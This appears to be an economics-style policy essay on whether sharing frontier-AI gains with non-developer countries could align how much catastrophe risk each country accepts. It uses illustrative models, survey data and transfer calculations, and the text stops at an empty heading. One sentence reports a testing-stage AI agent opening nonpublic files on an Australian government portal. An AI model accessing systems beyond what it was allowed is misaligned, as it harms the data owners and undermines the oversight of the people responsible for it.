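# Sharing the gains of frontier AI internationally: can it align the catastrophe risk that developer nations and other countries accept?

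## Why a developer nation and other countries would accept different risks from AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The companies that build them expect large profits, and some economists expect whole economies to grow much faster. Many researchers also think these systems could cause a catastrophe, for example if someone used one to make a biological weapon or if its operators lost control of it. Proposals for international benefit sharing would pass part of AI's gains to countries that build no frontier AI. Supporters usually defend these proposals on grounds of fairness, development or diplomacy. Sharing the gains may also affect how much danger the world runs, because the countries that decide how fast and how carefully to build frontier AI would suffer only part of the damage if it went wrong.

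### A cost that crosses borders

Economists call a cost that one party's decision imposes on others an externality. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river and harms the towns downstream. The owner weighs the profit against only their own costs, and so pollutes more than they would if they also counted the harm to the towns.

Catastrophic AI risk has the same structure, except that the country that causes the damage also suffers it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theory preprint, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" because a loss of control threatens both the developer and its rival. The technical term is a global public bad, the opposite of a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines a public good as something that is available to everyone and that one person can use without leaving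 less for others. A global catastrophe likewise affects everyone, and the harm to one country does not reduce the harm to another.

Small harms have already crossed borders. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, an American developer, had opened nonpublic files on the country's Medicare statistics portal (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*). OpenAI was still testing the system, and a government review found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data. Poorer countries have fewer resources to handle such incidents. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

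### Three levels of risk

An example with made-up numbers shows how the disagreement arises. Suppose that frontier AI, if all goes well, gives the world 100 units of welfare, with 75 going to a single developer nation (a country that hosts companies building frontier AI) and 25 to all other countries combined. If it ends in catastrophe, nobody gets the gain and the world loses 900 units, 300 in the developer nation and 600 elsewhere. Assume also that a unit of welfare counts the same everywhere and that each country cares only about its own average outcome.

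If the chance of catastrophe is 15%, the developer nation has an 85% chance of gaining 75, an expected gain of 63.75, and a 15% chance of losing 300, an expected loss of 45. Its expected net gain is 18.75, so it goes on building. The other countries have an expected gain of 21.25 and an expected loss of 90 from the same programme, which leaves them 68.75 worse off on average. The world as a whole is 50 worse off.

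A country's **acceptable risk** is the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still rather have the AI development than forgo it. This equals the country's gain divided by the sum of its gain and loss. With these numbers, it is 20% for the developer nation and 4% for the others, while a planner who counted every country's gains and losses would accept up to 10%. The countries all believe the same odds, and their acceptable risks differ only because the developer nation takes three quarters of the gain but bears one third of the loss. If the gains were divided in the same proportions as the losses, all three figures would be 10%, which is why a transfer might help.

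A party's acceptable risk determines only whether it would accept a given programme. Governments and companies also choose how fast to go and how much testing to do, and going faster may increase the gains up to a point. Suppose the developer nation can choose from four programmes, with gains and losses split as before. The last three columns of the table show each party's expected gain minus its expected loss.

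| Chance of catastrophe | World's gain if all goes well | Developer nation | Non-developer countries | Whole world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 40 | 26.7 | 3.9 | 30.6 |
| 4% | 100 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| 10% | 140 | 64.5 | −28.5 | 36.0 |
| 20% | 160 | 36.0 | −88.0 | −52.0 |

A country's **preferred risk** is the level it would choose from such a menu. The developer nation prefers 10% and the other countries prefer 1%. The planner's choice, 4%, is the **global optimum**. Preferred risk is lower than acceptable risk because a country's net benefit is largest at its preferred risk and falls to zero at the limit of what it accepts. The developer nation would take even the 20% programme over having no AI, but it would choose the 10% programme if it could.

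An offer can win other countries' consent without reducing the risk. A flat payment of 30 units from the developer nation would leave the other countries slightly better off with the 10% programme than with no AI, so they would accept it. The developer nation would still choose that programme over the safer ones, because it would owe the same sum whichever programme it chose.

Real governments are harder to rank than these columns suggest. The ranking depends on the shares, and a poor country that expected a great deal from AI in medicine or farming might accept more risk than a rich one that expected little. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the General Assembly in September 2026, governments outside the leading AI powers asked for a larger role in making the rules and wider access to AI. Pakistan backed calls to slow frontier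 AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." That position fits a country that worries about its share of both the gain and the loss. These statements are weak evidence of how much risk any government would accept, because no government put a number on it.

### Who builds frontier AI, and who can stop it

In late 2026 the developer nations are the United States and China. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, January 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), listed the same two and added that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to join them.

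How far China trails the United States depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* puts the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. Ownership of the hardware is even more concentrated, with five companies holding more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, quoted in The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*.

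"Who decides what chances we take?" Türk asked in the same speech. For now, the companies and the governments with legal authority over them decide. Only those governments can order a company to restrict access to its models. In June 2026, for example, a US government directive required Anthropic, another American developer, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update.

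A veto for other countries would need a rule that binds the developer nations, and Türk noted that no common rules exist to pace or steer AI development. The nearest candidate is a risk management framework that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in Barbados in November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop it within a year. Even then, it would not provide a veto. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," said Gill, who described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. Coalitions of the willing can lack the developer nations themselves. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) pointed out that the United States and China were both missing when 21 countries called for stronger oversight of the most powerful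 systems in September.

Non-developer countries have some leverage as customers. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued at the Barbados summit that companies should have to agree to security principles before they get access to markets. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, wanted a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, so that her government could cut off a model in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Such a switch would protect Barbados from a product it had bought, but not from a catastrophe that began in a laboratory abroad.

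### Rivalry adds a second distortion

The invented case had one developer nation. With two, each must also consider what the other will do, which can raise risk further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, where the winner takes nearly everything. A player that waits still faces the danger, because its rival may deploy and ruin them both. In this model, the possible ruin is the same whether a player deploys or waits, so only the prize affects its choice, and a larger catastrophe does not slow the race.

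Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result. Their two states choose between racing and pausing, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the value of winning, each state does better to pause. Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Tan starts with the race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given, while Roussel and colleagues let both states decide whether to race. It is an open question which is closer to the present. If Tan is right, a developer nation's own exposure to the catastrophe restrains it much less than the invented case assumed.

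Both models leave out the rest of the world. Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by pointing to the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent, which is reasonable for a study of who might race. Tan calculates that a player who fully counts its own ruin still deploys too early, because the total loss in a two-player game is twice what that player counts. The uncounted loss is larger still when countries that never entered the race are included.

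### What benefit sharing is meant to do

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate international access" to AI's economic and wider social benefits. This excludes ordinary diffusion, such as a phone app spreading because people buy it. The GovAI report lists the possibility that markets will spread the benefits unaided as one objection to sharing schemes. A scheme may give a country money, access to AI systems or the resources to build them.

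The report sorts the motives for sharing AI's benefits into three groups. The first is growth, since AI's gains may go mainly to rich countries and automation could erode poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without depending on foreign-controlled systems. The third is geopolitical. Developer nations might offer benefits to secure adherence to international safety standards, to ease an AI race, to strengthen collective security (for instance, by sharing defensive cyber tools), or to win allies and customers. These motives can conflict. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing on the developers' terms is likely to reinforce the concentration of power, and that the word "sharing" can disguise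 dependency.

This list does not include closing the gap in accepted risk as a separate aim. The argument about racing comes closest. Dennis and colleagues observe that racers may take on more risk than is socially optimal. A credible promise to share, they argue, would make losing less harmful and so give a lagging country less reason to race. Tan likewise finds that sharing enough of the prize with the loser can remove the pressure to deploy too early. Both arguments concern countries that could race, and most countries cannot. The case for paying those other countries has to rest on the developer nation's incentives, since sharing would leave it with less to gain from a risky programme. Moral arguments for sharing mostly don't address the gap either. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, defend everyone's claim to benefit materially from advanced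 technology and treat it as distinct from any right to a say in governing the technology or controlling its risks.

Using benefit sharing to align the risks that countries accept raises two questions. The first is whether transfers would bring the risk levels together. In principle, a transfer paid only if AI goes well would reduce what the developer nation keeps, and so the risk it would accept, while raising the risk that recipients would accept. Whether it also moves the developer nation's preferred risk towards the global optimum depends on the size and design of the payment, as the flat payment of 30 units showed.

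A developer nation might not keep its promise to share the gains from AI. Payment would fall due after it had become far richer and more powerful, when nobody might be able to make it pay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes this problem for the United States and China. Before the outcome is known, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but afterwards the winner has no incentive to share. Doubt about payment weakens the scheme for both sides. Recipients who think a promise has a 50% chance of being kept will count it at half its value, and a developer nation that privately expects to default has no reason to accept less risk.

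To answer these questions, a designer has to estimate the risk that each side would accept, work out how large a transfer would have to be, and choose what to share. The designer then has to draft a commitment. The best-known model is the Windfall Clause, a company's advance promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. The payment must also depend on the risk that the developer takes. How well companies and governments have kept similar promises gives some idea of how far to trust a new one.

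## Estimating the risk each country would accept

The invented example measured higher incomes and lost lives in the same units of welfare. A real estimate also needs a common unit, because the gain from AI is mostly extra consumption and the worst loss is everyone's life. Economists usually derive one from how much people or governments value avoiding a small risk of death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a version of which appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

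### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones imagines a society whose only choice is how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and brings a probability δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and survivors then enjoy the higher consumption permanently.

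The choice depends on how much people value extra consumption as they get richer. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and uses a standard family of utility functions with one parameter for risk aversion, γ. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. With γ = 2, utility is a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption, so it approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

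From the utility function u(c), Jones derives the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. A typical American figure for the value of a life is $10 million. Dividing this by the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left gives $250,000 a year, and Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption, or v = 6.

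Running the AI for one more year brings extra growth of g and an expected loss of life worth δ × v, so society should stop when v reaches g/δ. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and get less from each extra dollar. Jones assumes growth (g) of 10% a year and an annual chance of extinction (δ) of 1%, though he calls the 1% "completely made up". With these numbers, society should stop when v reaches 10.

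Under logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that society runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold, and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, society stops after 4.5 years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk. With γ = 3, it takes a 2% risk. If the annual risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, which is below today's v, so society should never switch the AI on.

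These are preferred risks, in the terms used earlier, while Jones's second model gives acceptable risks. It models a single choice between adopting AI, which carries a one-time chance of extinction, and continuing with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction at which adoption is still worthwhile.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
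| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones's August 2025 slides give the result for γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less". That fits the working paper's figure for γ = 3, but its figure for γ = 2 is more than twice as high.

Nobody knows which γ describes a real government. Jones leans towards values above 1 because, at 1 or below, society would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. The people making the decisions may be less cautious than the public. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. An estimate for a developer nation therefore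 depends on whether it uses the public's γ or the decision-makers'.

### Why longer lives change the answer

The last column of the table assumes that AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but extra years of life keep their value and can be compared directly with the years extinction would take away. Jones gives a simple case in which people live twice as long if AI succeeds, and a planner who adds up everyone's years of life without discounting the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

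Caring more about future generations can make the planner more or less cautious, depending on whether death rates also fall. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption as the benefit, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same. If death rates also halve, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer as well.

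Before using the high figures in the last column, I would ask whether the dangerous system is the only route to the longer lives. Jones's slides raise the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research. If a safer system could deliver most of the same cures a few years later, those cures would justify much less of the risk of building the dangerous one. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse.

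### Spending to reduce the risk

The models above treat the danger as fixed and are used to decide whether to accept it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, instead assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

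How much to spend also depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged about 8% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was low or the spending did little to reduce it.

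Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find a high willingness to pay. The planner in their model would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid an extinction risk that looks almost negligible, particularly when AI brings fast growth and the planner is patient.

This work matters for benefit sharing in two ways. First, even if a country would accept a 5% risk that nothing could lower, it might still gain by paying to reduce the risk to 2%, so its acceptable risk is a poor guide to how much danger it should settle for. Second, Jones's baseline counts only people alive today and uses American figures for the value of their lives. If the United States spends too little on safety even by that selfish standard, part of the excess risk comes from a failure inside the developer nation, such as companies ignoring the danger to their fellow citizens. Sharing the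 gains with other countries would not be the obvious remedy for that part.

### A simpler formula for separate countries

Jones's models treat humanity as a single population that shares the gains equally. The version below is an illustration, simpler than Jones's models, that allows the gain to differ between countries. It assumes that:

- a catastrophe kills everyone, so no country can escape its share of the loss;
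- if there is no catastrophe, AI multiplies a country's consumption by a factor G, immediately and permanently;
- without AI, consumption stays where it is;
- each country counts only its own people and considers the average person.

A country accepts a risk δ if (1 − δ) × u(after) ≥ u(before). Dividing both sides by the value of today's consumption, u′(c) × c, turns u(before) into v. With logarithmic utility, u(after) becomes v + ln G, and the acceptable risk is:

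δ* = ln G / (v + ln G)

This is the ratio from the earlier example, with ln G as the gain and v as the loss. With γ = 2, the gain is 1 − 1/G, so the formula becomes:

δ* = (1 − 1/G) / (v + 1 − 1/G)

However large G grows, 1 − 1/G stays below 1. With v = 6, the acceptable risk can therefore never exceed 1/7, or 14.3%.

| Growth in consumption (G) | Acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
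| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 21.2% | 11.8% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 14.0% |

Suppose a developer nation expects a 50-fold gain and another country expects to be 50% richer. With logarithmic utility, they would accept risks of 39% and 6%. With γ = 2, they would accept 14% and 5%. The gap is narrower with γ = 2 because wealth beyond the first few doublings then barely affects the developer nation's choice. Taking away part of a very large gain would therefore also have little effect on that choice, so γ is important in deciding how large a transfer should be.

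The 39% is higher than Jones's 33% mainly because it is the maximum acceptable risk in a take-it-or-leave-it gamble, whereas the 33% is the risk Jones's society takes when it can choose where to stop. At its preferred stopping point, that society gets a 55-fold gain. It would accept a risk of up to 40% for the same gain if the offer were take-it-or-leave-it.

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1% in Jones's second model, half the ceiling of 14.3%, because people who turn AI down still get richer by 2% a year. The simple formula ignores that growth and so overstates the risk that a cautious country would accept. The error is larger for fast-growing economies, which have more to lose from a gamble because they expect to become rich anyway. If growth without AI is 5% a year and Jones's other assumptions stay the same, the risk that infinite consumption justifies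 falls from 7.1% to about 4.1%.

### The problem with very poor countries

Jones argues that poor people would be more willing to gamble on AI, because extra consumption matters more to them. The model produces this result by applying the same utility function to everyone. With logarithmic utility, v falls from 6 for the average American to about 2.1 for a person who consumes one fiftieth as much, which is roughly the level Jones gives for the least developed countries. For a 50% rise in consumption, that person would accept a 16% risk, compared with 6% for the average American.

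With γ = 2, the same method fails at low incomes. Setting v = 6 at the American average gives v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a fraction of that average. Below one seventh of the average, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's numbers, v is negative. The model then implies that death is better than life and that any risk is acceptable. This result comes from extrapolating a curve fitted to American data far below the incomes it was fitted to, and is not a finding about poor people.

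The common utility function becomes questionable well before v reaches zero. Jones cites an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that v may not fall below 1, since people would give up their consumption to be alive to consume. With γ = 2, v drops below 1 when consumption falls below about $11,400 a year. For a country that consumes a quarter of the American average and expects AI to make it 50% richer, the function gives a v of 0.75 and an acceptable risk of 31%. If its people instead value a year of life at six times their own consumption, as Americans do, the acceptable risk is 5%.

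A designer should therefore choose v for each country directly, preferably from local evidence on what people give up to avoid a risk of death, and show the results for a range of values. With γ = 2 and a 50% gain, the acceptable risk is 14% if v = 2 and 5% if v = 6. Anyone who claims that a poor country would accept much more risk than a rich one should state which v they used. A low v would mean only that people are willing to take more risk for the same gain, perhaps because they are desperate. It would not mean that their lives are worth less, and it would be a bad reason to expose them to more danger.

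### Gains that arrive without a scheme

A non-developer country may gain a great deal from AI without any sharing scheme, and estimates of the risk it would accept should count those gains. People can already use AI systems from abroad, sometimes for free. If someone would pay $50 for a service that costs $10, the $40 difference is consumer surplus, which GDP largely misses. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* describes AI tools as "digitally distributed and low cost", and finds that adoption is running years ahead of the early internet or the personal computer. It cites Microsoft figures that put use at around 35% in the UK and over 60% in Singapore.

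Those are rich countries, and a count of users doesn't measure how much better off they are. Without national estimates of the benefit, a designer can only try several values of G. If cheap access and cheaper imports raise a country's consumption by 10%, it would accept a risk of about 1.5%. If they raise consumption by 50%, it would accept 5% or 6%.

Medicines could matter more than either. If a country can buy or copy a drug that AI helped to invent, its people gain years of life as well as money. If such drugs lengthened people's remaining lives by 5%, then under the simple formula with γ = 2, a country with a 10% consumption gain would accept a risk of about 6%, up from 1.5%. That is slightly more than it would accept for a 50% rise in consumption with no change in lifespan.

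These gains support an argument that benefit sharing is redundant. If AI goes well enough to create an enormous surplus, competition and trade may spread much of it to other countries. With γ = 2, a country that ordinary trade had made five times richer would already accept a risk of 11.8%, and no amount of extra money could raise that above 14.3%. A sharing scheme would add bureaucracy and political conflict while barely changing the risk that recipients would accept.

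I think the argument is right about that case, but it depends on the gains spreading. Access can disappear overnight, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed. Some people may also end up poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but cuts a typical household's by 25%, because the owners of private AI companies take a larger share. Chen had AI agents write most of the paper, and the numbers are assumptions, not forecasts. A designer should still consider this possibility, since a country that lost export work to automation could be in the household's position. With G = 0.75, the formula gives a negative acceptable risk, so the country would refuse AI even if it were perfectly safe.

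The redundancy argument also applies only to the recipients. A developer nation that sells AI cheaply to the rest of the world may still keep a 50-fold gain, and would then accept as much risk as before.

### Do people in poorer countries want more caution?

The surveys of 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest that citizens of non-developer countries are less wary of AI than Americans are. We might expect the opposite if those countries expect small gains from AI and fear large losses.

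Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries in spring 2025 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both (*How People Around the World View AI*). The median shares across countries were 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both. The United States, the leading developer nation, ranked at the top for concern, with 50% more concerned than excited. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

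Income does not explain all of Pew Research Center's results. Concern about AI was low in South Korea, a rich country, while about half of people in Brazil, a poorer one, were mainly concerned. Pew also found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI, so some of the lower concern in poorer countries may reflect unfamiliarity.

The polling company Ipsos asks whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In its polling for Stanford's 2025 AI Index, every country with a GDP per person below $36,000, adjusted for local prices, expected more benefits, according to Economics Observatory. Richer countries, except Singapore, were more cautious. Ipsos's next survey, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. On average, 52% said that AI products excited them and 53%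 that they made them nervous. Ipsos's *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) linked excitement to people's economic outlook. In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), Asia and Latin America were still more positive than Europe and North America.

Economics Observatory also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries that found workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic effects. The study suggests that poorer countries may see AI as a chance to modernise and make up for missing skills, while workers in rich countries worry more about losing their jobs. They may also know more about the dangers.

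These results are a reason not to assume that every non-developer country wants more caution than the United States. But they are weak evidence about acceptable risk, because none of the questions mentions a global catastrophe or gives a probability. Someone can like a translation app and still refuse a 1% chance that everyone dies. A favourable answer could come from expecting large gains, having a greater tolerance for risk, or thinking that the danger is tiny. The first two raise the level of risk a person would accept, but thinking that the danger is tiny does not.

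Researchers could ask people directly what risk they would accept. For example, they could ask respondents to suppose that experts agree a new AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise make people in their country 50% richer, and then ask whether its developer should go ahead. Other groups could be asked about a 5% or 10% chance, larger or smaller gains, or a promised payment from the developer nation. Researchers could put the same questions to officials and the public in the United States, China and a range of other countries, and compare the results with the formula's estimates.

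## Calculating how large a transfer would have to be

A transfer could make other countries willing to accept a programme they would otherwise refuse, and it could also lead the developer nation to choose a safer one. These aims need separate calculations because a sum that achieves one may do nothing for the other. Both calculations below are illustrations based on simple assumptions, not findings from published studies.

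### How much richer a country would have to become

The formula for separate countries started with a rise in consumption and gave the highest risk a country would accept in return. Rearranging it shows how large a rise the country would need before it accepted a risk δ. With logarithmic utility, AI must multiply consumption by at least:

G = e^(vδ / (1 − δ))

With γ = 2, the minimum is:

G = 1 / (1 − vδ / (1 − δ))

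The assumptions are the same as before. The table shows the required rise for two values of v, the number of years of consumption that a year of life is worth.

| Risk to be accepted | v = 6, logarithmic | v = 6, γ = 2 | v = 2, logarithmic | v = 2, γ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 37% | 46% | 11% | 12% |
| 10% | 95% | 200% | 25% | 29% |
| 20% | about 350% | impossible | 65% | 100% |

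For a risk of 1%, γ makes almost no difference. At 10% and v = 6, a cautious country needs to triple its consumption, while one with logarithmic utility needs to roughly double it. No amount of money would persuade the cautious country to accept a 20% risk, which is above its ceiling of 14.3%, but longer lives could. If AI extended everyone's remaining life by a quarter, that alone would make up for a 20% risk, since an 80% chance of living 1.25 times as long gives the same expected number of years.

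The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at about $118 trillion. The United States and China produced roughly $50 trillion of that, and all other countries produced the remaining $68 trillion. With v = 6 and γ = 2, those other countries would accept a 5% risk if their consumption rose by 46%. An increase of that size would cost up to $31 trillion a year, about as much as the United States now produces. The true cost would be somewhat lower, because countries don't consume all of their output.

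Only the gains from AI could pay for a transfer of $31 trillion. If the American and Chinese economies grew fivefold, it would take about 16% of their extra output. If they only doubled, it would take 62%.

The transfer has to supply only the part of the 46% rise in consumption that a country would not get otherwise. If cheap AI services and imports already raise its consumption by 10%, the transfer has to be worth 36% of its original consumption. If AI instead destroys its export industries and cuts its consumption by 25%, the transfer has to be worth 71%. These figures assume that recipients are certain of being paid, and any doubt raises the amount required.

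### Nobody can collect after extinction

Compensation usually reaches victims after the harm, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it. The money therefore has to arrive either before the outcome is known or if AI goes well. The table assumes the latter, so people accept a chance of losing everything in return for a better life if they survive.

Paying beforehand would give people something even if catastrophe followed, but the developer nation would have to raise the money before AI had generated it. Jones's figure of $100,000 for a 1% risk of death equals two and a half years of the average American's consumption. If people elsewhere valued their lives at the same multiple of their own consumption, the advance payment to all non-developer countries for a 1% risk could reach $170 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A partial advance is more realistic and would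 make recipients less dependent on a promise of later payment.

If a catastrophe left survivors, they could still collect. But the developer nation might have lost much of its wealth in the same disaster, and a fund held in its banks or in shares of its AI companies could be lost too.

Acceptance also does not by itself make anyone safer. The payment could even increase the danger if it ended foreign opposition that had been slowing the programme down. If a transfer is designed to reduce risk, the developer nation's choice matters more than the recipients' consent.

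### A sharing rate that makes everyone prefer the same risk

For the second calculation, let r be the chance of catastrophe and B(r) the world's expected gain from AI at that level of risk. A catastrophe costs the developer nation L_D and all other countries together L_N. The sharing rate, τ, is the fraction of the gain that goes to the other countries, and the developer nation would have all of the gain if it shared nothing. Each party wants the level of r that makes its own net benefit as large as possible:

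- the developer nation's net benefit is (1 − τ)B(r) − rL_D;
- the other countries' net benefit is τB(r) − rL_N;
- the planner's net benefit is B(r) − r(L_D + L_N).

As r rises, a little more risk brings a smaller and smaller extra gain, B′(r). The planner stops when this extra gain has fallen to the world's total loss, L_D + L_N. The developer nation stops when its own part of the extra gain, (1 − τ)B′(r), has fallen to L_D. They stop at the same point if 1 − τ = L_D / (L_D + L_N), which means that:

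τ = L_N / (L_D + L_N)

The sharing rate should therefore equal the other countries' loss share. At that rate, the other countries also stop where the planner does. The developer nation receives a fixed fraction of the world's net benefit and the others receive the rest, so they all rank the possible programmes in the same order. The result doesn't depend on the exact shape of B(r). If there are many recipients, each should get a share of the gain equal to its own loss share.

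The idea goes back to the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, who proposed in 1919 that each person's share of the cost of a public good, such as a road, should match the benefit that person gets from a little more of it. With those shares, everyone wants the same amount of the good. AI risk is a public bad, so the rule works in reverse, and each country's share of the gain matches its share of the harm. A well-known weakness of Lindahl's scheme is that people have a reason to misreport how much they value the good. Countries would likewise have a reason to exaggerate what they stood to lose.

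To see the size of the effect, suppose that the gain grows with the square root of the risk, r, that the developer nation bears 25% of the total loss, and that the globally optimal risk is 1%. If a catastrophe causes a worldwide loss of 1,000 units, the gain is then 200√r. The last three columns show each party's net benefit at the risk the developer nation prefers.

| Sharing rate | Risk the developer nation prefers | Risk the others prefer | Developer nation | Other countries | Whole world |
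| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 16% | 0% | 40.0 | −120.0 | −80.0 |
| 10% | 13% | 0.02% | 32.4 | −90.0 | −57.6 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.44% | 10.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| 75% | 1% | 1% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

A small share helps a little. Sharing 10% of the gains leaves the developer nation 7.6 units worse off and the other countries 30 units better off. Of those 30 units, only 7.2 come from the transfer. The rest come from the fall in risk from 16% to 13%. Even when it shares 50%, the developer nation prefers four times the optimal risk, and the programme has zero net value to the world.

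Sharing too much causes the opposite problem. At a rate of 90%, the developer nation would prefer a risk of only 0.16%, while the recipients, who would take most of the gain, would prefer 1.4% and press for faster development.

The preferred risks depend heavily on how quickly the gains level off. If the gain grew with the fourth root of the risk and the optimum stayed at 1%, the developer nation would prefer about 6% without sharing and 2.5% with a sharing rate of 50%. The rate that aligns everyone would still be 75%. An estimate of the correct sharing rate is therefore more reliable than an estimate of how much risk sharing would prevent.

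### Why the developer nation would refuse

At the 75% rate, the developer nation's net benefit is 2.5 units, one sixteenth of the 40 units it had without sharing. The nation keeps a quarter of the gain, and the gain is a quarter as large because the programme is safer. A government that considers only its own citizens' interests would not agree to this voluntarily.

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that people can often settle an externality by bargaining. If a rancher's cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops, the two can agree on the number of cattle that maximizes their combined profit, whether or not the rancher is legally liable for the damage. If the rancher is liable, they pay for the damage, and if not, the farmer pays the rancher to keep fewer cattle.

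Developer nations are like a rancher who is not liable, because no binding rule gives other countries a right to be free of the risk. In the example, cutting the risk from 16% to 1% makes the world 90 units better off, so a bargain is possible in principle. But the total gain at 1% risk is only 20 units. Even if the developer nation kept all of it, its net benefit would be 17.5, so the other countries would have to pay it another 22.5 to bring it back to the 40 it gave up. They would still be better off, with a net loss of 30 instead of 120.

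That payment would go in the opposite direction to benefit sharing. It would also reward a country for running a dangerous programme, and other countries might start programmes in order to be paid to stop. Each paying country would have a reason to let the others pay, since a safer programme protects them all. Coase's example has two neighbours, whereas the IMF's database covers 197 economies.

If other countries did have a right to refuse the risk, the developer nation's alternative to the 75% rate would be no AI at all, so it would be better off accepting the rate and keeping 2.5 units. Between these extremes, a developer nation might accept a high sharing rate in return for something else, such as a rival's agreement to the same rule, access to markets or protection from sanctions. Those would need to be worth at least 37.5 units in this example. Lower rates are easier to justify, since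 a rate of 10% would cost the developer nation about a fifth of its net benefit.

### Fixed sums, shares and thresholds

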